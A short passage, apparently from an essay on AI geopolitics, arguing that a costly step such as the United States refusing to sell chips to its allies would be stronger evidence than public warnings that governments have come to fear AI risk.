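Leaders' beliefs several years from now are harder to estimate than numbers of chips. Both governments still treat AI mainly as a contest with each other, which does not suggest much shared fear. Public statements would be weak evidence of a change, because a government can warn of danger without giving anything up. Refusing to sell chips to its own partners would be stronger evidence, because it requires a large sacrifice. The countries closest behind the two are American allies and customers, so the United States would have to make most of that sacrifice, starting years before any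 of them caught up.
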